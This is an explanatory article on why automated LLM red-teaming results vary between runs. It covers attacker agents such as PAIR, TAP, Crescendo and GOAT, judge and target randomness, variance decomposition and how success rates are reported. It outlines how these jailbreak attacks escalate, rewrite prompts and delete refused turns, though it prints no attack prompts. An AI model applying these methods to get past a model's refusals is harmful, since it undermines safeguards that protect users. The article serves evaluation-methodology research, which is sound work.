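# Run-to-run variation and repeatability of results from LLM attacker agents

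## How an attacker agent tests a model, and why two runs differ

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Red teaming means attacking a model to find out where those refusals fail. People can do this by hand, and a second language model can do it in much greater volume. The attacker agent is that second model together with its prompt and the code that controls it. The model under test is the target. A judge, which may be another model, a simpler classifier or a person, decides whether the attack succeeded.

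Such a test usually produces one percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Repeating the test with the same settings usually gives a different percentage. For example, *AMT-X* (2026) lists 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6% for three runs of one attacker on the same 42 attacks.

### One conversation from start to verdict

A test starts from a list of goals. Each goal is one harmful request or forbidden action that the attacker tries to obtain, and public benchmarks supply ready-made lists; JailbreakBench, for instance, holds 100. A conversation is one complete exchange between attacker and target about one goal, from a fresh start. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, describe a typical loop:

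1. The control code writes the goal into the attacker's instructions, along with descriptions of seven attack techniques.
2. The attacker produces an observation about the conversation so far, a thought about progress towards the goal, a strategy, and a message. The control code forwards only the message, which reaches the target as if an ordinary user had typed it.
3. The target replies. It may comply, refuse or answer in part.
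4. The control code adds the reply to the attacker's record, and the attacker writes its next message on the basis of the whole exchange.
5. After at most five turns the loop stops.
6. The judge checks the target's replies. If it labels any of them unsafe, the conversation counts as a success.

Many other agents stop as soon as a judge reports success, and the turn limit ends only the conversations in which the judge never does. The judge's errors therefore affect how long the conversation runs, since a false report of success ends it early and a missed success leads the attacker to try again.

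*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds five published attacks from interchangeable parts, and its notation shows how each turn depends on the earlier ones. The history $H_{t-1}$ is everything the attacker and target exchanged before turn $t$. An adaptive attacker draws its message $q_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the goal, the strategy, any earlier scores and $H_{t-1}$. The target $M$ then replies with $r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$, and both messages are added to the history. Anything that varies in the first turn is therefore part of the input to every later turn, for both the attacker and the target.

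### Four attackers: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and GOAT

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which the attacker writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score, and rewrites the prompt. The attacker keeps a full record of its attempts, while the target receives each prompt without the earlier ones.

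*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR with a method called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). The attacker writes several variants of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that no longer pursue the goal before any are sent to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and only the best-scoring prompts go into the next round.

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that opens with a harmless question related to the attacker's goal and escalates in small steps that build on the target's own replies. When the target refuses, the automated version deletes the refused message from the target's history and tries another, while the attacker keeps a record of the refusal.

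GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), the system in the numbered steps above, also holds a continuous conversation. Its attacker picks one of its seven techniques, or combines several, based on the target's last reply.

The table gives the main settings in the original papers. "Open" means that anyone can download and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). "Hosted" means that users can reach the model only through its provider's programming interface (API).

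| Attacker agent | Model that writes the attack | What the target receives | Limit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mixtral 8x7B (open) | Each prompt alone | 30 parallel attempts of 3 prompts per goal | Llama Guard (open) |
| TAP | Vicuna-13B (open) | Each prompt alone | 10 rounds per goal, at most 10 prompts kept per round | GPT-4 (hosted) |
| Crescendo | GPT-4 (hosted) | The conversation, without refused messages | 10 turns and 10 rewordings per conversation | GPT-4 (hosted) |
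| GOAT | An unnamed model trained to help with any request | The conversation | 5 turns per conversation | Llama 3 70B (open) |

In PAIR and TAP, the target starts afresh at every prompt, so the word "conversation" fits poorly. The nearest equivalent is one complete attempt by the attacker on a goal.

The targets in these four papers, GPT-4 and its contemporaries, are long out of date, but the attack methods are still in use. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) ran automated Crescendo 20 times for each model and goal through PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing toolkit. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared Crescendo with four other attacks on the same budget, counting only successes on which three judges agreed. Crescendo was the strongest on three of four targets. On the fourth, GPT-5, it reached 18.3% of goals, while the best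 of the other attacks reached 25.2%.

### Tokens, temperature and seed

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software draws one of them, which is called sampling. Chao and colleagues therefore write the target's reply $R$ to a prompt $P$ as a random draw, $R \sim q_T(P)$. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an exact repeat of a long reply can be very rare. If each of 150 tokens had a 90% chance, that exact reply would come up about once in seven million replies.

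Temperature controls how often the attacker picks less likely words. Suppose its next word can be "general", "detailed" or "short", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. To apply a temperature $T$, the software in effect raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they move closer together, to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely word. A related setting, top-p, excludes the least likely words. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, "short" drops out because the other two words already account for 90% of the probability.

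The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. Software makes the same draws when the seed, the input and the computation are all the same, but any of the three can change between runs. Chao and colleagues ran their targets at temperature 0, with a fixed seed for the GPT models, but ran the attacker at temperature 1 to encourage variety. Even a perfectly repeatable target repeats its reply only if it gets the same prompt, and an attacker that samples freely will seldom write the same prompt twice.

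Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatability either. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks, and scores still varied between runs at temperature 0. They point to the limited precision of computer arithmetic, parallel processing, hardware-specific shortcuts and the way a server batches requests. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. The study tested coding agents, but attacker agents run on the same kind of software.

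Lowering the temperature also changes what the test measures. One of the coding models solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same control code. For attacks, the average can hide this effect. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled Llama 2 models' replies to 100 harmful prompts, and the success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A tester who sets every temperature to 0 may therefore measure something different from how the model behaves in deployment, where it runs at its normal settings.

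A judge that is a language model can vary in the same way, while one that applies fixed rules adds no randomness. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) computes its main scores by fixed rules from the target's recorded tool calls and attributes all the remaining variation to the attacker's dialogue. That seems too strong if the targets also sampled their replies, since those replies are half of the dialogue.

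### How one word can reverse a verdict

Take the three-word example again and let the attacker write its first message twice, with the same goal and settings. The example is invented.

| Stage | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Asks for a *general* account of a harmless neighbouring subject | Asks for a *detailed* account of the same subject |
| Target's reply | A broad survey with no warning | A brief answer and a warning about where the subject leads |
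| Attacker's next move | Picks up a point from the survey and asks for more | Drops the subject and tries another approach |
| Later turns | The target goes on adding to its own earlier text | The target refuses until the turn limit |
| Verdict | Success | Failure |

Suppose also that a conversation succeeds half the time after "general", one time in ten after "detailed" and one time in five after "short". The overall chance of success on this goal is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.35$. The chance that two conversations about the goal end in opposite verdicts is $2 \times 0.35 \times 0.65$, or about 45%, even though the set-up is the same for both.

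Real targets can be this sensitive to wording and context. Russinovich and colleagues took a three-message sequence that had succeeded against Llama 2 70B, with a mild goal (a paragraph containing a swear word), and removed or altered single messages. The model had a 99.9% chance of complying with the third message when both earlier messages were present, and a 17.3% chance without the first. When they reworded the third message to name the subject instead of referring back to the model's own text, the chance fell below 1%. They estimated these chances from the first word of the reply, in one short example on one model, so the figures illustrate a mechanism but give little evidence of how common it is.

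Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of coding-agent transcripts token by token and found that they often first differed within the first few percent of the text, after which the agents followed different solution strategies. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes how the same cascade can lead an agent to produce a secure solution in one run and a vulnerable one in the next.

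But many differences in wording do not change the outcome. Russinovich and colleagues ran automated Crescendo ten times per model on each of 15 tasks. On one task, the attack succeeded every time on every model, even though the conversations presumably differed. Chance matters most for goals that the target resists only some of the time.

### What an attack success rate estimates

A run is one pass of the attacker over the whole set of goals, here with one conversation per goal. If the judge's verdict $y_i$ on goal $i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the ASR of a run over $n$ goals is

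$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

Each verdict has an underlying probability $p_i$, like the 0.35 above, that a conversation about that goal will succeed under those settings. The aim is to learn the average of the $p_i$, which can't be observed directly. The ASR estimates it from one set of draws. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients in a trial survived, that is a fact about those patients, and a claim about the treatment requires an inference from them to other people.

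Papers should also state the denominator of a success rate, because they use the same name for rates calculated over different totals. Russinovich and colleagues report that automated Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4 in 56.2% of conversations, but on 98% of goals when one success in ten conversations was enough to count a goal as achieved.

Even the underlying average success rate depends on the goals, attacker, limits and judge as well as the target. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with an attack called X-Teaming, which succeeded on 56.6% of goals under its original generous budget but 31.8% under a cap of ten interactions. Another attack scored 71.1% on the same target by its own judge but 12.0% when three judges had to agree. A statement such as "GPT-5 has an attack success rate of 57%" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the attacker, goals, budget and judge.

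### Chance variation and a changed set-up

The variation described so far comes from chance alone, with the set-up unchanged. The $p_i$ stay fixed, the verdicts vary randomly around them, and more conversations bring the estimate closer to the true average.

A change in the set-up shifts the $p_i$ themselves. This usually happens because a provider alters or withdraws a hosted model. For the invented goal, if an update to the attacker model swapped two of its word probabilities, so that "detailed" had 0.6 and "general" 0.3, the chance of success would drop from 0.35 to 0.23. Someone who looked only at the two rates would conclude that the target had become safer, even though it had not changed. Running a thousand more conversations would make the estimate of 0.23 more precise but would not return it to 0.35.

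Russinovich and colleagues warn that safety training can make an attack model resist writing the attack. An update that makes a hosted attacker more cautious could therefore lower the ASR against every target at once. In their set-up, GPT-4 was also the judge and one of the targets, so one provider's decisions could affect all three roles. For targets, Zhang and colleagues caution that results for hosted models may reflect the provider's surrounding safeguards, such as input filters, as well as the model itself. A provider could change those filters without changing the model's name or weights.

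Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR themselves and note that their success rates differ from those in the original paper. Chance, a different model version or a different setting could produce such a gap. Telling these causes apart takes repeated runs and a record of the model version and settings used in each run.

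## Measuring how much variation comes from the attacker, the target and the judge

When two runs of the same test disagree, the attacker may have written different messages, the target may have answered the same messages differently, or the judge may have scored similar conversations differently. Knowing which of these contributes most to the variation is useful because some remedies take more computation than others. Scoring a stored transcript again takes one call to the judge, while finding out what else the attacker might have tried requires a whole new conversation.

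### The law of total variance

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. For a verdict that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely. The law of total variance divides it into two parts that add up exactly. If $Y$ is the verdict and $X$ is something that happened earlier, such as the attacker's opening, then

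$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])$ measures how much the chance of success varies between openings, and $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)]$ is the average variance that remains once the opening is fixed.

Suppose an attacker pursues one goal and opens with approach A or approach B equally often. Conversations that open with A succeed 70% of the time, and those that open with B succeed 10% of the time. The overall rate is 40%, so the total variance is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. Each opening's success rate differs from the overall rate by 0.3, so the choice of opening contributes $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The remaining variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ after A and $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ after B, which averages to 0.15.

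That variance of 0.15 still includes variation from the attacker's later messages, the target's replies and the judge. To separate out the judge's part, suppose that 20% of the A conversations and 10% of the B conversations end in a borderline transcript, which the judge calls a success half the time, and that the judge always gives the same verdict on any other transcript. Borderline transcripts then make up 15% of the total, and each has a verdict variance of 0.25. The judge's randomness therefore contributes $0.15 \times 0.25 = 0.0375$, and the remaining 0.1125 comes from the attacker's later messages and the target's replies.

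The same law can divide a whole conversation, turn by turn. Let $p_0$ be the chance of success before anything happens, $p_1$ the chance once the attacker has sent its first message, $p_2$ the chance once the target has replied, and so on up to $p_m$, which is the verdict itself and equals 0 or 1. Then

$$p_0(1-p_0) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\big[(p_j - p_{j-1})^2\big].$$

Each squared change belongs to the model that acted at that step, so the attacker's share of the variance is exactly the sum over the attacker's steps. In the example, the attacker's first message moves the chance from 0.4 to either 0.7 or 0.1, which again gives 0.09. However, this method takes a lot of compute because estimating each $p_j$ requires dozens of continuations from the same point.

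A share calculated this way depends on both the attacker and the target. If the target refuses everything, every $p_j$ is 0, so the attacker's share is 0 no matter how much the attacker's messages vary.

The split also matters for margins of error. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) applies it to an attack on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The attack succeeds when the agent selects one target image among several. The image's position affects the result, but the experiment uses every position equally often, so differences between positions don't add to the variation between repeats of the experiment. Treating all $n$ trials as one pool would therefore overstate the variance of the success rate by $V/n$, where $V$ is the variance between positions. Likewise, the average of $n$ conversations would have a variance of $0.15/n$ if a tester made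 exactly half the openings A, against $0.24/n$ if the attacker chose freely. Differences in difficulty between goals don't add to run-to-run variation either, because every run attempts the same goals once each.

The same experiment included only one trial of each combination of images and position, so variation from the agent's sampling can't be separated from variation due to the choice of the other images. Similarly, when a run has only one verdict per conversation, the judge's randomness can't be separated from the other sources of variation.

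### Experiments that isolate each source

To isolate a source, the tester stores everything that came before it and runs the remainder again.

| What the tester keeps | What runs again | What the variation measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | The judge | The judge's randomness | 0.0375 |
| All of the attacker's messages | The target and the judge | Target and judge together | Not specified |
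| The opening only | The rest of the conversation and the judge | Everything after the opening | 0.15 |
| Nothing | Everything | The total | 0.24 |

Replaying all of the attacker's original messages works well for PAIR and TAP, where the target receives each prompt alone. It works badly for Crescendo and GOAT, because their later messages respond to the target's original replies, and the target may reply differently on a replay. For these attacks it is cleaner to fix the conversation history up to one turn, collect many target replies to the same message, and let the attacker continue from each.

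For a single goal, a tester might collect 40 openings, continue each one ten times and judge every transcript five times, which makes 400 conversations and 2,000 verdicts.

Small numbers of replays exaggerate the differences between openings, because each opening's observed rate carries its own sampling error. With five replays per opening and one verdict each, the observed rates in the example would have a variance of about 0.12, although the true figure is 0.09. For $n$ openings with $m$ replays each and observed rates $\hat p_i$, a standard correction is

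$$\hat V_{\text{opening}} = s^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{m-1},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the observed rates. With 50 replays the correction is small, at about 0.003.

A judge inside the attack loop needs separate treatment. *ATTCK-R* (2026) describes an attacker that plans each turn around the judge's latest verdict, and notes that a wrong verdict can redirect the turns that follow. Re-scoring the finished transcript misses this effect. The simplest solution is to count the in-loop judge as part of the attacker and have a separate judge score the finished transcripts.

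Fixed scoring rules, like those in the social-engineering benchmark *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), remove the final judge's randomness. But in the hardest quarter of *SEA*'s tasks, another language model plays an accomplice who confirms the attacker's story when the target tries to check it. The accomplice adds another source of randomness, and repeating the whole test would not show which model caused a difference in results.

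### Freenor and colleagues' replay experiment

A search found no studies that vary the attacker and the target separately in multi-turn conversations and report how much of the variation comes from each. The closest is a single-message experiment by Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They had GPT-4o write 384 different attacks on a simulated application and sent each one unchanged to the target 50 times. GPT-4o also played the target and the judge, and all three roles ran at temperature 1. This produced 19,200 verdicts and a separate success rate for each attack.

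Many attacks had a success rate near zero, and another group had clearly higher rates. Chance in the target and judge could not produce that pattern alone. If every attack had the same 20% chance of success, the observed rates over 50 replays would form one cluster around 20%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. So some of the variation came from what the attacker happened to write. Some also came from the target and judge, since many attacks succeeded on some replays and failed on others.

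Freenor and colleagues also used the results to improve the attacker's instructions, by showing an optimiser pairs of similar attacks with different outcomes. Selecting pairs by their success rates over 50 replays improved the instructions more than selecting them by one success and one failure. This fits the view that a single verdict is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

The paper does not report variance shares, although its data could be used to calculate one share for the attacker and a combined share for the target and judge. The target's and judge's shares cannot be separated because every replay received both a new reply and a new verdict. The experiment also does not cover attackers that adapt over several turns.

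### *The Great Pretender*: judge temperature, target temperature and seed

*The Great Pretender*, by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit of Qualcomm (2026), is the broadest study of randomness in automated attacks. It tested PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Best-of-N. Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies of one request until the judge reports a success. The five targets were open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters: three Llama models from Meta, one Gemma model from Google and one Granite model from IBM. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The goals came from JailbreakBench, and each attack ran with five seeds. The study covers 11 of the 40 possible combinations of attack, target and judge.

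Each test had two stages. In the attack stage, the attack searched for a prompt that worked. In the scoring stage, the researchers sent the stored prompt to the target again and judged the reply up to ten times. In both stages, they varied the target and judge temperatures between 0, 0.5 and 1.

| What they varied | Change in the success rate |
|---|---|
| Judge temperature while scoring, from 0 to 1 | A fall of 15 to 54 points when all ten verdicts must be "harmful" |
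| Target temperature while scoring | At most 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Seed | At most 20 points in most configurations, 50 in one |
| Judge temperature during the attack | At most 8 points, but up to 30 for Best-of-N with the larger judge |
| Target temperature during the attack | At most 14 points for smaller targets, up to 18 for the 70-billion-parameter one |

The judge-temperature result is the study's closest equivalent to judging one stored transcript repeatedly. At judge temperature 0, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave the same success rate as requiring one. This suggests that all ten verdicts were on the same reply, since a target sampling at a temperature above 0 would otherwise have written different replies, some of them probably harmless. If so, the drop at higher judge temperatures comes from the judge alone.

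Crescendo had the largest drop, from 86% at judge temperature 0 to 32% at temperature 1. The paper contradicts itself about this change. According to the list of contributions in its introduction, a higher judge temperature inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points. According to its results section, the rate falls by up to 54 points when success requires ten unanimous verdicts. The results section is the better guide, because unanimity is harder to reach when the judge's verdicts vary.

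The 54-point fall may also overstate how noisy the judge is. If a judge labels a harmful reply "harmful" with probability $q$, all ten verdicts on that reply are "harmful" with probability $q^{10}$. A fall from 86% to 32% implies a $q$ of about 0.91, if $q$ is the same for every reply and the other 14% never count as successes. Such a judge would mislabel a harmful reply about one time in eleven. With only one verdict per reply, it would lower the success rate from 86% to about 78%. The 54-point figure is therefore not a good guide to how much judge temperature affects tests that score each conversation once.

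The number of goals affects how to read the rest of the table, but the paper gives two different figures. The results section mentions a set of 10 prompts, on which one changed verdict moves a run by 10 points. The appendix on confidence intervals gives 1,000 prompts and five seeds, for 5,000 trials. The smaller number is much more plausible because JailbreakBench holds only 100 harmful goals. The rates of 86% and 32% are also exactly 43 and 16 successes out of 50, the number of trials that 10 prompts and five seeds would give. With 50 trials, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, compared with 1.4 points for 5,000 trials.

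On that scale, an 18-point change with target temperature could be random variation, and a real effect of 10 points could go unnoticed. The data from Monteuuis and colleagues therefore can't support their conclusion that papers need not report the target's temperature during scoring. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that temperature can considerably change an individual prompt's chance of success while barely changing the average.

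Their advice on seeds has a similar weakness. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds for an absolute success rate, but consider it unnecessary to report the seed when the aim is only to rank attacks. A run on 10 prompts, each with a 50% chance of success, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/10}$, or about 16 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of five such runs is 2.33 standard deviations, or about 37 points. The gap would be smaller if some prompts nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed, so 37 points is roughly the most that chance produces on average. Spreads of up to 20 points are well below that. Even the 50-point spread is not unusual, since five such runs would show a gap of 50 points or more about a quarter of the time.

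The modest spreads therefore don't show that seeds are unimportant. The attacks kept the same order across seeds in this study, which is reassuring for large differences. A ranking from one seed still needs as much caution as a rate from one seed, because the order would not hold reliably for attacks with closer success rates. On 10 prompts, an attack with a true success rate of 60% would score below one with a true rate of 50% in about a quarter of single-seed comparisons, and the two would often tie.

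A new seed restarts all the sampling in the attack stage, including the target's replies and the verdicts that guide the search, so changing the seed does not isolate the attacker either. Monteuuis and colleagues never varied the attacker's temperature, so its contribution remains unknown. They also caution that their targets are open models with relatively limited safety training, and that hosted models with extra filters may behave differently.

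### A judge can be consistent and still wrong

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts more repeatable but does not ensure they are correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models under several attacks, including PAIR. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. One judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

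These figures come from a difficult sample, because people labelled only the replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they rated 5,205 of these 6,642 replies harmless, although the percentages beside those counts are swapped. The sample leaves out the obvious refusals that end most failed attacks, so a judge should be much more accurate over a whole run. But the flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in the ASR.

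If a judge makes the same error every time it scores a transcript, rescoring shows no variance. The error still shifts the success rate, by different amounts for different attacks and targets, because it depends on how a reply is written. The judge may pass one conversation and fail another that is equally harmful but written in a different style. A variance split would attribute that difference to the attacker or the target, because it doesn't appear when the judge rescores a stored transcript. Only human labels on a sample of transcripts can reveal the error.

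Adding more judges may not help much. Schwinn and colleagues found harmful requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, which suggests that they share weaknesses. *ATTCK-R* raises a related concern that a judge which misreads one conversation may also misread others with a similar structure. Such errors do not cancel out over a longer run.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. If the measured ASR is 60% and people confirm half of those verdicts, the corrected rate is 30%. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. An attack that tries thousands of variants has many chances to produce a harmless reply that the judge mislabels as harmful. The correction accounts only for false alarms,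 because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had classified as safe.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove variation

Rounding differences can change a reply even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) explains why these differences vary from one request to the next.

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a much larger one can lose the small one. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and a language model adds long lists of numbers for every token.

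The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the software divides the sums among the processor's cores differently depending on the batch size. He argues that the same batch would give the same result every time, which challenges the common explanation that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. The variation comes from the load on the server, and no user can see or control how many other people are sending requests. An attacker agent also adds to this load if it runs many conversations at once.

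Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same harmless question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 another. When Thinking Machines replaced the routines whose order of addition depended on batch size with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds with them and 26 seconds with the original ones.

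Someone who holds the weights of the attacker, target and judge could therefore repeat a whole conversation exactly. This is useful for checking a log or finding a fault in the control code, but it does not make the success rate more certain, because the repeat is still the same single sample from the many conversations that could have happened.

Users of hosted models do not have this option, and the models differ widely in repeatability. In an appendix to *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 prompts, all harmless to stay within the provider's terms of service, ten times each to two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several of the prompts had short factual answers, such as the capital of France, so the long replies in a typical attack would probably match less often.

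An exact-match rate doesn't measure how often the verdict will change. Two replies can differ by only a comma, and most differences that small don't affect the final score. They matter more within a conversation, because they feed into the attacker's next message. A judge that outputs only a short label has fewer chances to diverge than one that writes out its reasoning first, which may be why Llama Guard's verdicts were so stable at temperature 0 in the Qualcomm study.

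### What 60,000 coding attempts add

The largest measurement of run-to-run variation in agents comes from software engineering. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models with two sets of control code at two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Automated tests checked whether each attempt had fixed the software fault.

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the 12 combinations, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Switching to temperature 0 never reduced the standard deviation. For one combination it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, but that rise may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

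Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the point at which two attempts at the same task first differed. The median moved from the 5th token to the 56th for DeepSWE-preview, and from the 9th to the 32nd for Qwen3-32B. Even the temperature 0 medians are very early in a transcript that runs to thousands of tokens.

Such a difference can change whether an attempt succeeds. Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, produced the same 93 tokens in two attempts at fixing a bug in the web framework Django. It then wrote that it would "search" for the relevant code in one attempt and "check" the source in the other. After writing "search", it looked only in the file where it expected the code to be, put its change in the wrong place and failed. After writing "check", it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

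The same mechanism applies to attacker agents, which also base each step on the full text so far. Their conversations can still diverge at temperature 0, but later.

The size of the spread does not carry over, partly because 500 tasks is a large set. If the variation per task is the same, the standard deviation of the score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to 3.4 points on 100 tasks and 10.6 points on 10. On the 42 attacks in *AMT-X* it would be about 5 points, and the highest and lowest of three runs would typically differ by about 9. The three runs reported in that paper differed by up to 12 points, which is fairly close, though one set of three runs is weak evidence. The number of runs that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend for detecting an improvement therefore does not apply directly to a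 smaller set of goals.

Attack conversations also have sources of randomness that the coding experiment lacked. A target can answer the same message in different ways, whereas a command that a coding agent repeats will usually give the same output. A language model judge is also much less consistent than automated tests. Both differences suggest that results for each goal vary more in attacks than in coding.

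Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because early differences have more time to grow, but they did not test length separately. Longer attacks could be more or less variable, because an attacker with more turns can also recover from a bad start, as Crescendo does after a refusal. If the extra turns raise the chance of success on a goal from 50% to 95%, the variance of the verdict falls from 0.25 to about 0.05, even though the conversations may differ more.

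## Choosing the unit of repetition and the success rate to report

Before working out how many repeats a test needs, a tester has to decide what counts as one repeat and which success rate to estimate. If two out of ten conversations about a goal succeed, the success rate for that goal could be 20%, 78% or 0%, depending on how the tester combines the verdicts.

### What counts as one independent repeat

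The usual formulas for margins of error assume that repeats are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect another's chance of success. Whether repeats are independent depends on what the attacker keeps in memory and when the control code erases it.

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes R³, an attacker that learns from its mistakes within a conversation. After each reply, a judge gives a risk score. If the score is no higher than the best so far, the control code rejects the exchange and deletes it from the target's history, while a separate language model notes for the attacker what failed and why. The attacker then tries again, with a limit of 20 messages per conversation. About half of all turns are rejected.

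The conversation is the independent unit because the control code erases the notes before each new one. Within a conversation, each retry builds on the earlier ones, so counting 20 messages as 20 separate trials would be wrong.

In TAP, the unit of repetition is a whole search on one goal, because a strong prompt in one branch can cause another branch to be pruned. Similarly, if an attacker makes k attempts at a goal and carries notes from one to the next, the unit is the full set of k attempts. Getting a second independent result requires erasing the notes and making all k attempts again.

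*AutoRedTeamer*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), keeps even more in memory: past test cases, the attacks it chose for them, and a running success rate for each attack. For every new case, it looks up similar earlier ones and reuses what worked. The result for the fiftieth goal therefore depends on the first 49, so an independent repeat requires erasing the memory and restarting the whole campaign.

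| Attacker | What carries over | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing | One altered request and its reply |
| Crescendo, GOAT, R³ | Earlier turns of the same conversation | One conversation |
| TAP | The best prompts from all branches | One complete search on one goal |
| AutoRedTeamer | Results from earlier goals | One campaign |

Ignoring this dependence can make a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose an attacker with a long memory works through 100 equally difficult goals. In half of its campaigns it finds a good technique early and succeeds on 60% of the goals, and in the other half it succeeds on 20%. A tester who ran one campaign and treated its conversations as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points for the success rate. The true standard deviation between campaigns is about 20 points, and adding goals to the same campaign would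 barely reduce it.

Every repeat must also start from the same state. AutoRedTeamer can load memory from earlier sessions. Campaigns that all load the same saved memory are independent repeats of an attacker with that memory, but a campaign that loads the previous campaign's memory continues that campaign. AutoRedTeamer also searches recent research papers for new attacks and adds them to its library, so the tester needs to freeze the library too.

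The goals can also change. When AutoRedTeamer starts from broad risk categories, it generates test cases and replaces those that keep failing, which can raise the success rate even if the target stays the same. Zhou and colleagues turned off this generator when they compared attackers on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests.

### Three success rates for the same target

Over $n$ goals with success probabilities $p_i$, the three rates estimate

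$$\text{ASR}: \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{ASR@}k: \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{all-}k: \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^k .$$

ASR@k is the share of goals on which at least one of k conversations succeeds. It suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success. The all-k rate is the share of goals on which all k conversations succeed. It is useful to a developer who wants attacks that trigger a fault reliably, to check whether a repair has worked. Single-conversation ASR fits a service that blocks an account after one attempt.

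Two targets with the same ASR can differ greatly on the other rates:

| Rate | Target A: every goal has a 20% chance | Target B: one goal in five always succeeds, the others never do |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 20% | 20% |
| ASR@5 | 67% | 20% |
| All-5 | 0.03% | 20% |

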